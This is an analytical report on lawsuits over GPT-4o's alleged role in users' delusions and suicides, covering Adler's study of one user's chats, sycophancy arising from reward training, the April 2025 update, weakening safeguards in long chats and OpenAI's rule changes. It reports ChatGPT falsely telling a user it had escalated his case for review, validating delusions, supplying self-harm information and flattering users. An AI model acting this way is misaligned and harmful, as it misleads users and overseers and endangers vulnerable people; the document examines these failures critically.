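Steven Adler worked at OpenAI for four years, including on safety, and left with a public warning in January 2025 that AI companies were moving too fast. With Brooks's permission, he studied the full exchange, which runs to more than a million words, and published his analysis that October. (Brooks's complaint dates it to October 2024, months before the conversations took place.)

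Adler tested ChatGPT's replies with classifiers, programs that read a message and judge whether it shows a particular trait. OpenAI had developed these ones itself as part of research with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and had made them public, as Landymore explains in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*. In one conversation, with more than 200 messages from ChatGPT, the classifiers flagged:

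- 90.9% for affirming that the user was unique
- 85.9% for unwavering agreement
- 83.2% for excessive validation
- 81.8% for constant positivity

These figures cover a single conversation, though Landymore presents them as describing ChatGPT's messages to Brooks in general. Adler's caption warns that the rate varied between conversations. The figures are also hard to interpret without knowing how often the classifiers flag harmless chats. A tutor who cheerfully confirms a string of correct answers might also score highly on agreement and positivity. The figure for affirming the user's uniqueness is more informative, because few ordinary conversations would warrant that in nine messages out of ten.

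The analysis is stronger as evidence that OpenAI could have detected the problem. Adler told Fortune that the company had classifiers that could detect the excessive validation, but that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop" (Nolan, 2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*). OpenAI could have found out that something was wrong by checking a sample of conversations, without interrupting every one, although acting on the classifiers in hundreds of millions of live chats is harder than running them on one man's chats afterwards.

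Adler also examined ChatGPT's responses when Brooks asked it to report itself. It told Brooks that it would pass the conversation on for review, and later that it had marked it as a "high-severity incident". ChatGPT could do neither, and it could not see whether OpenAI's automatic systems had flagged anything. It was so insistent that Adler, who knew how the systems worked, began to doubt himself and asked OpenAI whether they had changed. OpenAI confirmed that they had not. Unlike most of the plaintiffs, Brooks can therefore point to a statement by ChatGPT that OpenAI has acknowledged as false. This also lends support to the Shamblins, because ChatGPT repeatedly promised their son a human, but none came.

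OpenAI's human staff did little better in Adler's account. He found their replies to Brooks mostly generic, such as one explaining how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. The email about a critical failure was clearly not generic, but it does not seem to have led to much. *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT* lists Adler's main recommendations, which are to stop misleading users about what a chatbot can do, staff support teams with people trained to handle such reports, and use the safety tools that already exist. Adler also wants chatbots to nudge users towards ending long sessions and starting fresh ones. Brooks escaped his delusion by putting the same claims to a chatbot with no history of agreeing with them, which suggests that fresh sessions could help.

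OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had been talking to an earlier version of ChatGPT, and that the company had since improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, with advice from mental health experts. OpenAI did not dispute Adler's findings in that reply.

### How far the four accounts match

DeCruise, Irwin and Brooks used ChatGPT for ordinary purposes from 2023, and Madden's lawyers do not say when she began. In 2025, each of the four talked to ChatGPT about something they already cared about, and it treated them or their ideas as extraordinary. It helped give their beliefs a structure, such as DeCruise's tiers or the plan to restore Irwin's grandfather. They came to believe that friends and relatives could not understand or, in Madden's case, did not exist. Each then lost a job, a semester, a reputation or a great deal of money because of these beliefs.

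Some of this similarity comes from the lawyers. The same two groups represent Irwin, Brooks and Madden, and the complaints for Irwin and Brooks share long passages that are nearly identical except for the name. Brooks's complaint alleges a "fatal injury" in California, although he is alive and lives in Canada. DeCruise has a different lawyer, but he sued after the earlier cases had been in the news. For these reasons, the quoted messages are better evidence of a pattern than the complaints' accounts of what happened.

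Oddly, time comes up in three of the cases. Irwin's ChronoDrive and Brooks's chronoarithmics date from the same month. ChatGPT came up with the name chronoarithmics, but it is unclear who chose ChronoDrive. Ceccanti had also supposedly solved a paradox about time. Three cases are too few to prove much, and time is a popular subject with amateur physicists, but it looks as though GPT-4o may have tended to steer people towards certain themes.

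The accounts differ more on earlier illness. The lawyers say Irwin, Brooks and DeCruise had no relevant psychiatric history, but ChatGPT's saved notes on Irwin mention a "deep depression" after his breakup, and DeCruise had experienced trauma. Brooks's complaint says the harm is worst among people already at risk, such as autistic people, which would include Irwin. Of the four, Brooks has the fewest known risk factors, so his case is the best evidence that ChatGPT can cause delusions in someone who was well.

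His case is also the least clearly one of psychosis. He kept asking for evidence, ChatGPT kept giving him false evidence, and he dropped the theory soon after Gemini contradicted it. Being misled by ChatGPT explains much of his behavior, and more than it would for the others. It does not explain everything, since most people would not spend 14 hours a day on a theory or come to fear surveillance over it.

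Madden, DeCruise and Irwin all ended up in hospital, and DeCruise and Irwin say they have still not fully recovered. Being contradicted did not end Irwin's delusions as it had ended Brooks's. Irwin's family argued with him and took away his phone, and he told them they had ten minutes to return it.

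## Which features of GPT-4o are blamed, and how do they work?

The plaintiffs tell very different stories but blame the same five features of GPT-4o: its memory, its humanlike and empathetic language, its sycophancy, its prompts to users to continue, and its availability at any hour. Edelson PC set out the list for the Raines, and the lawyers behind the November suits repeated it almost word for word in the petition that the San Francisco Superior Court granted. The match shows that the lawyers share a theory, not that eight sets of plaintiffs noticed the same features independently.

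Four of the five features worked roughly as OpenAI intended. The exception is sycophancy, which OpenAI discourages in its Model Spec, its published document on how its models should behave.

### Memory

On its own, a language model starts each chat with no information from earlier ones. ChatGPT's memory feature saves short notes about the user and gives them to the model along with new messages. OpenAI turned it on by default, and Adam Raine left it on. Edelson PC says the feature stored his values, tastes and beliefs, and calls the result a "comprehensive psychiatric profile".

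The firm makes two complaints about memory that are in tension. One is that the notes made ChatGPT seem to understand Adam better than any person could. The other is that OpenAI made too little use of them, since GPT-4o treated each new request as innocent despite months of evidence that he was in danger. The second complaint is stronger, because a system that can recall a boy's tastes can also recall that he has tried to kill himself.

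OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

### Humanlike language

GPT-4o produces phrases like "I understand" and "I'm here for you" the same way it produces any other text, by continuing the conversation in a style that its training favored. Susman Godfrey's *Complaint* (2026), filed on behalf of Kristie Carrier, gives examples from ChatGPT's messages to her daughter Alice, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal who killed herself in July 2025. When Alice wrote that she was thinking about suicide, ChatGPT replied that she needed someone to sit in the darkness with her, and added, "Let me be that person." It later wrote that it remembered what had really happened in a quarrel between Alice and her partner, though its only information about the quarrel came from her.

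Carrier's lawyers argue that OpenAI chose this style deliberately, and they cite Altman's description of *Her*, a film about a man who falls in love with an AI, as "incredibly prophetic". The remark is weak evidence, but the lawyers hardly need it, since OpenAI advertised GPT-4o's natural manner at launch. It is harder to establish what the company knew about the danger. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) listed "risks related to anthropomorphism and emotional overreliance" among the subjects that needed more research. (Anthropomorphism means treating something that isn't human as if it were.) So OpenAI was aware of the general risk in 2024, but this doesn't show it knew that particular users would come to harm.

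Removing the warmth may also have drawbacks. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) had 877 people read conversations between a chatbot and a user and rate the chatbot. Higher ratings for sycophancy consistently came with higher ratings for empathy. People disliked obsequious replies but responded well to excited ones, which the scale also counts as sycophantic.

### Invitations to continue, at any hour

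GPT-4o often ends a reply with a question or an offer. Its last message to Alice Carrier included a question about what she wanted to do next and ended with "I'm with you." The model writes these endings as part of its reply, and training can make them more common if people rate them well. The lawyers call this pattern "algorithmic insistence on multi-turn engagement", which suggests a separate mechanism that counts messages and prolongs the conversation, but nobody has shown that one exists.

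Crisis line volunteers also ask open questions and try to keep callers talking, but they do so to get callers to safety. Carrier's lawyers acknowledge that ChatGPT gave Alice a crisis number the day before she died, but object that it also kept inviting her to stay with it.

Constant availability is the hardest of the five features to call a defect, because ChatGPT had it before GPT-4o and search engines have it too. It matters in combination with the others, since a user can keep confiding in ChatGPT at hours when a friend would have stopped replying. Adam Raine's sessions often ran past 2 a.m., and Zane Shamblin's last one ended at 4:11 a.m.

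### How training can reward agreement

GPT-4o could learn to flatter people through its training, without anyone at OpenAI telling it to. OpenAI starts with a model that has learned from a large amount of text, then trains it on examples of good replies. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to a prompt, the company's system scores them, and the training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The scores combine several "reward signals", such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

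Such signals often come from people who see two replies to the same message and pick the better one. A second program, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices and can then score far more replies than people could read. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) explains that this method is weak because raters have to reduce everything they think about two replies to one choice, and a reply that agrees with the user tends to look better. The paper cites earlier experiments by Sharma and colleagues, in which raters preferred sycophantic replies to correct ones at significant rates.

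In a hypothetical example, a user describes a new theory of numbers and asks whether it is a breakthrough. Reply A politely explains why the theory fails, while Reply B calls it revolutionary.

1. A hundred raters compare the replies. Most cannot check the mathematics, and 60 of them choose B. The odds in favor of B are 60 to 40, or 1.5.
2. The reward model turns these odds into scores. In the usual formula, the gap between the scores is the natural logarithm of the odds, so if A scores 0, B scores about 0.41.
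3. Before this training, the model would have written A 70% of the time and B 30%. Reinforcement learning multiplies the odds of B by *e* to the power of (gap ÷ β). The number β controls how closely the model has to stick to its old behavior. If β is 0.2, the odds grow by a factor of about 7.6.
4. The odds of B go from 3 to 7 to about 23 to 7. The model now writes B about 76% of the time.

Training has therefore turned a modest preference among the raters into a strong tendency in the model. 40% of raters preferred the honest reply, but users get it less than a quarter of the time. A smaller β would make the shift larger.

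*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) tries to trace this chain in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), from biased comparisons to biased scores to a more agreeable model. According to the paper, earlier work often left it unclear whether the scores, the training method or both were responsible. The question isn't settled. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), whose title disputes the usual explanation, measures sycophancy at different stages of training and tests separately whether a model gives in when a user disputes a fact, echoes a user's opinions, or protects a user's self-image.

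If the usual explanation of sycophancy is right, OpenAI could have made GPT-4o sycophantic without intending to. That fits a claim that the company was careless about a known side effect much better than it fits the families' claim that the company engineered sycophancy on purpose.

### The April 2025 update

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began replacing GPT-4o in ChatGPT with a new version, and finished the next day. The company expected the change to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance. By Sunday staff could see that something was wrong, and that night they edited the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

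The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked like an improvement on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

Another invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that the main signal favors a candid reply and the thumbs favor a flattering one.

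| | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Main signal | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Users' thumbs | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Total if thumbs count for 20% | **0.72** | 0.58 |
| Total if thumbs count for 50% | 0.60 | **0.70** |

The replies and their separate scores stay the same. Only the weights change, and training starts to favor flattery.

OpenAI's tests missed the new version's sycophancy. The model did well on the company's standard test questions, but none of the tests OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy. Researchers at the company were studying emotional reliance and the mirroring of users, but their work was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who got the new version seemed to like it. People tend to like being flattered, so this test was unlikely to reveal the problem.

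Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update despite their unease because the signals from users were positive. It later called this "the wrong call".

OpenAI published two accounts of the update. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, it said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the replies had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, criticized this account as "relatively thin" and welcomed the much fuller one of 2 May. In the second, OpenAI admitted that the update had also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions, and that such behavior could raise concerns about mental health. It said that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT‑4o "for a while" and conceded that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal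 advice had not been a primary focus.

In the line about disingenuous replies, OpenAI was describing a single update, which it released almost two weeks after Adam Raine died. Edelson PC and Susman Godfrey both quote the line as if it described GPT-4o in general. Carrier's lawyers blame the update for a more servile tone, but their first example is a message from 21 April, three days before the rollout began.

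The withdrawn version explains little of the harm in these cases. Lacey, Shamblin and Enneking died in the summer, and Brooks spent three weeks on his theory in May. Only Irwin, who began discussing physics with ChatGPT in April, may have used the withdrawn version at a critical stage. The plaintiffs therefore have to show that the version of GPT-4o OpenAI went back to was also too sycophantic.

### Why safeguards can weaken in long chats

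On 26 August 2025, the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most*. The company said that its safeguards worked better in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might point to a hotline when someone first mentioned suicide, but give an answer that broke the rules after many more messages.

OpenAI did not explain the cause in detail, but the way these models work suggests one. The model rereads the conversation each time it replies. At first this is a message or two, which probably resembles much of the material used in safety training. After several hundred messages, most of what it reads is a chat with its own tone and private jokes, and the model tends to continue in the same vein. If it has already answered three similar questions, a refusal would break the pattern. In a very long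 chat, the earliest messages may also no longer fit into what the model can read at once.

Starting a new chat can cause the opposite problem, because it leaves out the warning signs from the old one. Amaurie Lacey opened four chats on his last day. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) that a request can look harmless in one conversation but alarming when read with an earlier one.

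Edelson PC points out that GPT-4o scored 100% on OpenAI's single-message test for self-harm instructions, but 73.5% on a test made up of longer conversations. Both figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report on GPT-4o's successor. They measure how often the model avoids an unsafe reply, though the firm describes them as success rates for identifying requests for self-harm instructions. OpenAI deliberately made the second test harder, so length accounts for only part of the gap. Even so, unsafe replies in about a quarter of hard cases is a poor result, and the single-message test did not reveal the problem.

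OpenAI published the system card on 7 August, 19 days before the Raines sued, so Edelson PC isn't quite right that OpenAI hid this weakness until the lawsuit forced it to speak. But the card is no defence for the period before 7 August, which includes all of Adam's chats.

The firm also tries not to rely too much on the admission. It cites the weakening as a defect but also calls it a "distraction" from OpenAI's decision to drop an earlier rule that ChatGPT should refuse to discuss self-harm. It adds that ChatGPT often gave Adam no warning even in a first exchange, which, if true, means long chats cannot be the whole explanation.

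The weakness persisted after GPT-4o. In May 2026, OpenAI reported that new measures had improved safe responses by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI did not give the rate before the change, so the remaining failure rate is unknown.

### The self-harm classifiers

ChatGPT also has safeguards outside the model, including classifiers that score each message for self-harm, violence and other categories. The classifiers only produce scores, so OpenAI has to decide what score flags a message and what happens next.

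Edelson PC counted 377 flagged messages in Adam Raine's chats, including 181 that scored above 50% confidence. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025, but OpenAI's systems never ended a conversation.

So more than half of the flags had a confidence of 50% or less. Even a very accurate classifier raises many false alarms when it scans every message. The firm cites OpenAI's claim that its moderation software can detect self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy. Suppose it classifies 99.8% of messages correctly, and one message in 1,000 really concerns self-harm. In a million messages, it would catch 998 of the 1,000 real cases but also flag 1,998 harmless messages, so two thirds of its flags would be false. This is a good reason not to cut someone off after one flag, but it hardly justifies doing nothing about 20 flags a week from a user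 whose saved notes give his age as 16.

The lawyers say OpenAI's systems recorded these scores at the time, but this is not certain. OpenAI also offers its moderation software to outside developers, and the family had Adam's chats, so the lawyers could have run the messages through the software themselves. If they did, the counts show only what OpenAI could have detected.

OpenAI says its classifiers automatically block ChatGPT replies that go against the model's safety training, with stronger protection for minors. In an August 2025 post, it admitted that the classifiers had missed some, usually because they underestimated how serious the content was. Human reviewers looked at cases in which a user planned to hurt someone else and could refer them to the police, but OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy. Joshua Enneking had asked ChatGPT what would make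 reviewers report a chat, but by OpenAI's description, his plans to harm himself would not have led to a report.

Edelson PC argues that OpenAI could have done more, since ChatGPT refuses to reproduce copyrighted books and once refused to make Adam a picture of a public figure. But users can keep typing after such refusals, so the comparison is a good argument for blocking dangerous answers and a weaker one for ending chats, which could leave a suicidal person with nobody to talk to.

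### How sycophantic are GPT-4o and its successors?

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, which became ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, has the clearest comparison of its sycophancy with GPT-4o's. OpenAI tested the models on conversations that resembled real ones and could draw out a bad reply. GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its slower reasoning model 0.040, where lower is better. In early tests with real users, the fast model gave sycophantic replies 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

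The comparison used the latest version of GPT-4o, from after the April rollback, so the model OpenAI went back to was still almost three times as sycophantic as its replacement. This is the plaintiffs' best evidence that the problem was wider than one bad update. It also shows that OpenAI could greatly reduce sycophancy once it trained against it, though not necessarily that it knew how to in May 2024.

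GPT-5's drop in sycophancy may be smaller than it looks, because OpenAI used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training, which in effect trained the model for the test. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the launch, describes the drop as good in the short term but warns that training against visible flattery may eventually produce subtler flattery that users don't notice.

A low sycophancy score is also weak evidence of how a model treats someone who is losing touch with reality. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports tests of GPT-5 on difficult conversations with users who showed signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. The August version gave an acceptable reply in 27.3% of them, and an updated version from October did so in 92.6%. On unhealthy emotional reliance, the score rose from 50.7% to 97.6%. OpenAI built these tests around cases that its models were getting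 wrong, so the low scores do not reflect ordinary use, though Irwin's and Madden's conversations were also out of the ordinary.

Those tests did not include GPT-4o. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports a direct comparison in which outside experts reviewed more than 1,800 replies and GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer problematic answers than GPT-4o.

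Researchers outside OpenAI have since questioned whether tests like these match what users see. The tests often use the API, the connection that software developers use, rather than the app. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares the two, partly with 1,000 forum posts by people whom other readers had judged to be in the wrong. It checks whether a model soothes them, avoids direct advice or accepts their version of events. According to its title, the two differ, which is a reason for caution about laboratory figures because the plaintiffs used the app, in some cases for many hours a day. The study uses GPT-4o itself to grade the replies. Applying a scoring guide is a different task from comforting a user, but it would be good to see the results with another judge.

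### Was engagement the motive?

Besides its admissions about the April update and long chats, OpenAI wrote in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that GPT-4o had, in rare cases, "[fallen] short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency". It has not conceded that these failings caused any deaths. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that, in its answer to the Raines' lawsuit, the company said Adam's full chat history shows his death "was not caused by ChatGPT".

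OpenAI also denies that it built these features to keep people talking. The families allege that it wanted users to become emotionally dependent because that brought growth, and they point out that the company's value rose from $86 billion to $300 billion in little more than a year. OpenAI answers in a post that it does not measure success by time spent, and that less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that the product worked. But it says in the same post that it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and by that measure someone who confides in a chatbot every night would count as a success.

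According to The Decoder, a leaked OpenAI strategy paper from January 2025 described "interactions with real people" as competition for ChatGPT. That looks especially bad beside the Shamblins' account of how their son stopped answering their calls. But OpenAI could have listed its rivals for people's time without training a model to cut users off from their families.

OpenAI's financial incentives are mixed. Long chats don't earn it money directly, because a subscriber pays the same for ten messages as for a thousand and every reply uses computing power the company has to pay for. But user loyalty helps it keep subscribers and attract investors.

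The April update is the best-documented case of OpenAI putting popularity ahead of caution. But OpenAI was seeking users' approval, measured by thumbs-up ratings, which is different from seeking more hours of use. Neither OpenAI's posts nor the reported line from the strategy paper shows that the company rewarded GPT-4o in training for longer conversations. The families would need internal records to prove that.

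## Did OpenAI release GPT-4o too early, against internal warnings?

OpenAI probably rushed GPT-4o's release, judging by remarks from its own staff. The complaints tend to conflate this with a second claim, that someone at the company warned before the launch that the model would harm suicidal or delusional users. There is very little public evidence of such a warning.

Since they first sued, the Raines have alleged that Altman moved up GPT-4o's release to compete with Google and that this "made proper safety testing impossible", the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported. In October 2025 they added the more serious accusation that OpenAI had twice weakened its rules on self-harm to keep users engaged.

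### The launch, link by link

According to Edelson PC, Altman learned in spring 2024 that Google would present its new Gemini model on 14 May, and he moved GPT-4o's launch from later that year to 13 May. The firm says OpenAI then squeezed months of planned safety tests into one week, and that Altman personally overruled safety staff who asked for more time for red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. Kristie Carrier's lawyers give much the same account in her *Complaint* of June 2026.

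| Claim | Where it comes from | How direct it is |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o came out on 13 May 2024 | OpenAI's launch announcement | Direct |
| Altman chose the date to beat Google | Both complaints, with no source named | Fits the dates, but unproven |
| Testing took a week instead of months | Press reports that the lawyers cite | Second-hand |
| Altman overruled staff who wanted more time | Both complaints, with no source named | Unproven |
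| The safety process failed | An unnamed employee | Second-hand, but from inside OpenAI |
| Safety leaders left because of the launch | The timing, and one leader's public statement | Direct on safety culture, indirect on GPT-4o |

The staff remarks are the best evidence of haste. The unnamed employee said that OpenAI "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". According to Edelson PC, the preparedness team later admitted that its work on GPT-4o was "squeezed" and "not the best way to do it". But that team checks new models for catastrophic risks, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. Another month of those tests would probably not have revealed how GPT-4o would answer a boy who had confided in it for half a year.

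The firm adds that OpenAI's safety framework required outside auditors and highly qualified evaluators for high-risk systems. OpenAI used the tests that the families call rushed to rate GPT-4o medium risk at most, and under that rating the requirement did not apply.

Carrier's lawyers have stronger quotations, but some of them may be about other models. Their *Complaint* contrasts GPT-4o's one week of testing with more than six months for GPT-4, and quotes a tester who called the cut "reckless" and a "recipe for disaster". The quotation is from a Financial Times article of April 2025, eleven months after GPT-4o came out, so the tester may well have meant a newer model. The lawyers also write that Altman "infuriated" Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, by rushing launches, but their source is a Bloomberg article from November 2023, six months before GPT-4o. People testing GPT-4 found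 some dangerous capabilities only after two months, which is more useful evidence that one week is too short.

Sutskever resigned the day after the launch. Jan Leike, who co-led the team working on how to control far more capable future AI, followed a few days later. Edelson PC says the rushed launch triggered these departures. Leike wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products", but he was describing a long decline over "the past years". He also complained that the team had struggled to get enough computing power for its research. William Saunders, an OpenAI research engineer, described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates.

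Leike and Saunders are better witnesses than unnamed employees because a court can question them. But neither mentions users' mental health in the lines the lawyers quote. Other staff may have had reasons to keep quiet. Carrier's lawyers cite a July 2024 Washington Post report that employees had complained to the US financial regulator, alleging that OpenAI illegally barred them from disclosing safety risks.

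Altman replied to Leike at the time that "we have a lot more to do". In April 2025, on the day Adam Raine died, a TED interviewer asked Altman about the resignations. Altman pointed to OpenAI's track record and said that the company learned to build safe systems by releasing them while the stakes were relatively low.

### What did OpenAI test?

OpenAI scored GPT-4o for severe risks, but not for harm to users' mental health. More than 70 outside experts tested the model. Organizing that many people in a week would be hard, so the "one week" in the press reports probably refers to a final round of internal tests.

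OpenAI mentioned emotional reliance in GPT-4o's system card but was slow to test for it routinely. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) said the company was adding emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for future models. It described the company's measures for suicide and self-harm as "longstanding".

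This supports the families' view that OpenAI sold a humanlike companion without routinely checking whether people became dependent on it. But it also weakens the claim that haste was the problem, because if the standard tests did not cover emotional reliance, OpenAI could have run them for six months and still missed it.

It is less clear whether the launch tests included long conversations about suicide. Edelson PC infers from GPT-4o's scores in the GPT-5 system card that OpenAI tested the model almost entirely on single messages. Those scores, published in August 2025, are good evidence that GPT-4o was weaker in longer conversations, but only indirect evidence of what staff tested in spring 2024.

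Many months also passed between the launch and the deaths, and OpenAI kept changing GPT-4o in that time. According to Carrier's *Complaint*, OpenAI introduced the memory feature in September 2024 and updated the model in November 2024 and January 2025. Her lawyers write that ChatGPT replied to Alice appropriately throughout 2024, "until updates to the product's design" changed this. Alice was using GPT-4o for most of that year. If the lawyers are right, the version that OpenAI supposedly rushed out responded acceptably to Alice for more than seven months, and the fault lay in OpenAI's later changes.

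### Did OpenAI weaken its rules on self-harm?

The Raines filed their amended complaint on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Relaxed Self-Harm Safeguards Before Suicide, Suit Says*, 2025). The family's side said in a summary, *News Alert* (2025), that new evidence changed their theory "from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct". The evidence is a series of public documents in which OpenAI set out how ChatGPT should behave.

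| Date | What OpenAI wrote | How the Raines' lawyers read it |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm | Refuse any discussion of suicide |
| 8 May 2024 | Do not "encourage or enable self-harm"; do not "change or quit the conversation" | Keep the user talking first, avoid encouragement second |
| 12 February 2025 | The same ban, under its own heading; "never change or quit the conversation" | Self-harm is no longer off limits, and the model need only "take extra care" |

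The July 2022 guidelines were narrower than the lawyers suggest. They covered requests for content that promotes self-harm, and a user who writes "I want to die" is not making such a request. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave* explains that human reviewers used such guidelines to rate sample answers and the model generalized from their ratings, so the guidelines were not a program that blocked certain words. OpenAI updated the guidelines in December 2022, according to Fortune (2023), so they had already changed before 2024.

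Carrier's *Complaint* contains good evidence that ChatGPT did not refuse every discussion of suicide under the old guidelines. In March 2024, two months before OpenAI replaced those guidelines, Alice asked ChatGPT how to deal with suicidal thoughts. It suggested that she talk to someone she trusted, call a helpline, consider therapy and make a safety plan. Her lawyers call this reply appropriate. Under the rule as the Raines' lawyers describe it, ChatGPT would have replied "I can't answer that", which would have been worse.

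### The May 2024 rules

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024) came out five days before GPT-4o. It contained rules, which neither users nor outside developers could override, and defaults, which they could. The ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm was a rule, and OpenAI illustrated it with a refusal to answer a question about suicide methods. The instruction not to quit the conversation was a default. *News Alert* mistakenly reverses this priority by calling staying engaged the "primary directive" and the ban a secondary one.

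Edelson PC quotes the passage about not quitting the conversation but leaves out the next sentence, in which OpenAI refers readers back to the rule against enabling or encouraging self-harm. In OpenAI's example of what to avoid, a user says he might kill himself and the model replies that it is uncomfortable and would rather discuss something else. OpenAI seems to have meant the passage to stop ChatGPT from abandoning people, though a model could also learn from it to keep them talking.

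The firm has a better point about another default, "assume best intentions". ChatGPT answered Adam Raine and Amaurie Lacey after each gave an innocent explanation, and a model trained to assume good intentions is easy to mislead in this way. But OpenAI's May 2024 Model Spec told the model to ask clarifying questions when a request was markedly unclear, although the firm says the rushed document forbade ChatGPT to ask what a user intended. The February 2025 version, published nine months after the launch, does include a note against asking questions to decide whether to refuse.

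It is also unclear how much the May document influenced GPT-4o. OpenAI wrote in it that "we have not yet used the Model Spec in its current form", though parts drew on guidance already in use. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) likewise describes the document as combining existing documentation, the company's own research and newer work. So although OpenAI published these rules on 8 May, ChatGPT's behavior may have changed earlier, later or not at all.

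### The February 2025 revision

OpenAI (2025) published the next major version two months before Adam died. Edelson PC says OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from the list of disallowed content, which still included copyrighted material, and moved them to a section on "risky situations". Self-harm and copyright are in different sections, but the section on risky situations contains a rule headed "Do not encourage self-harm", which has the highest level of authority in the document. OpenAI again illustrated the rule with a refusal to discuss methods, but this refusal was much longer and included a crisis line. The instruction to "never change or quit the conversation" has less authority, so the ban should take precedence if the two conflict.

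*News Alert* nevertheless says that OpenAI downgraded the ban to "take care". Even the amended complaint says the February version still stated that ChatGPT "must not encourage or enable self-harm". The complaint also gives two dates for the removal of the old refusal rule, May 2024 in one part and February 2025 in another.

They have a reasonable argument that the tone changed. OpenAI replaced "should not" with "should never", asked for a "supportive, empathetic, and understanding environment", and encouraged the model to help users explore what they were experiencing. In a September 2025 open letter that the firm cites, a group of clinicians instead recommended that ChatGPT respond to any suicidal thought by saying that it was not human, that it could not give the support the person needed, and that the person should contact someone trusted or call 988.

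The lawyers' main evidence that the revision mattered is the share of Adam's chats containing self-harm language, which by their count rose from 1.6% in January to 11% in March and 17% in April. But they allege that ChatGPT was already giving him information about methods in January, before the revision. His own state was also getting worse. A change in the rules would have affected all users, so OpenAI's records for other people before and after 12 February would be a much better test than one boy's chats. OpenAI also cautioned in the February document that its models in use did "not yet fully reflect" it.

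eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen’s Death* reports that OpenAI would not discuss the specifics of the amended claim and said that it continuously refines its systems. When it announced the February revision, the company had said that it was giving people more freedom to explore ideas while "ensuring that guardrails remain in place". It does not seem to have accepted the family's criticism of the layout. OpenAI (2025) issued another version five days after the amended complaint and kept the section on risky situations.

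The Raines would have a stronger case if they argued that OpenAI failed to make GPT-4o follow OpenAI's own rules. Both versions of the rules banned much of what ChatGPT allegedly did to Adam, such as giving him information about methods and offering to help with a farewell letter. Failing to enforce those rules would be serious, but it is a different accusation from deliberately removing a safeguard. Jay Edelson told TIME that relaxing the safeguards was an "intentional decision" to "prioritize engagement". Neither version gives engagement as a reason for the changes, so he would need internal messages to prove it.

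### Testimony from Musk v. Altman

Some former insiders have now testified under oath. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, had sued the company and Altman for putting profit ahead of its mission, and the case went to trial in spring 2026. Carrier's lawyers quote press coverage of the trial in her *Complaint*:

- Helen Toner, a former board member, testified that Altman decided to launch GPT-4 Turbo, an earlier model, without a review by OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board.
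- Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, testified that Altman lied to her about a model's safety review.
- Sutskever testified to spending about a year gathering evidence of what he called Altman's "consistent pattern of lying".
- Natasha McCauley, another former board member, said that the board had real doubts about whether it could trust what Altman told it.

This is better evidence than anonymous remarks, and it makes it easier to believe that OpenAI overruled its safety team. But Toner and McCauley lost their seats after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, so they were not on the board when GPT-4o came out. Murati's testimony could matter more, depending on which model she meant, but Carrier's lawyers do not name it. The jury found for OpenAI on 18 May 2026 because Musk had sued too late, so it did not rule on the company's safety record.

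Florida's *Complaint* also relies on Altman's character. It quotes a board member who told the New Yorker that Altman "is unconstrained by truth". Even if that description is fair, it does not show what Altman knew about GPT-4o.

### Was the danger known?

A company that skips a test while rushing a launch may be careless without knowing what the test would have found. Carrier's lawyers are seeking punitive damages, which punish a defendant on top of compensating the plaintiff, so they allege "conscious disregard" for the safety of vulnerable users. Similarly, TIME writes that the Raines will have to prove that OpenAI knew of the risks and disregarded them.

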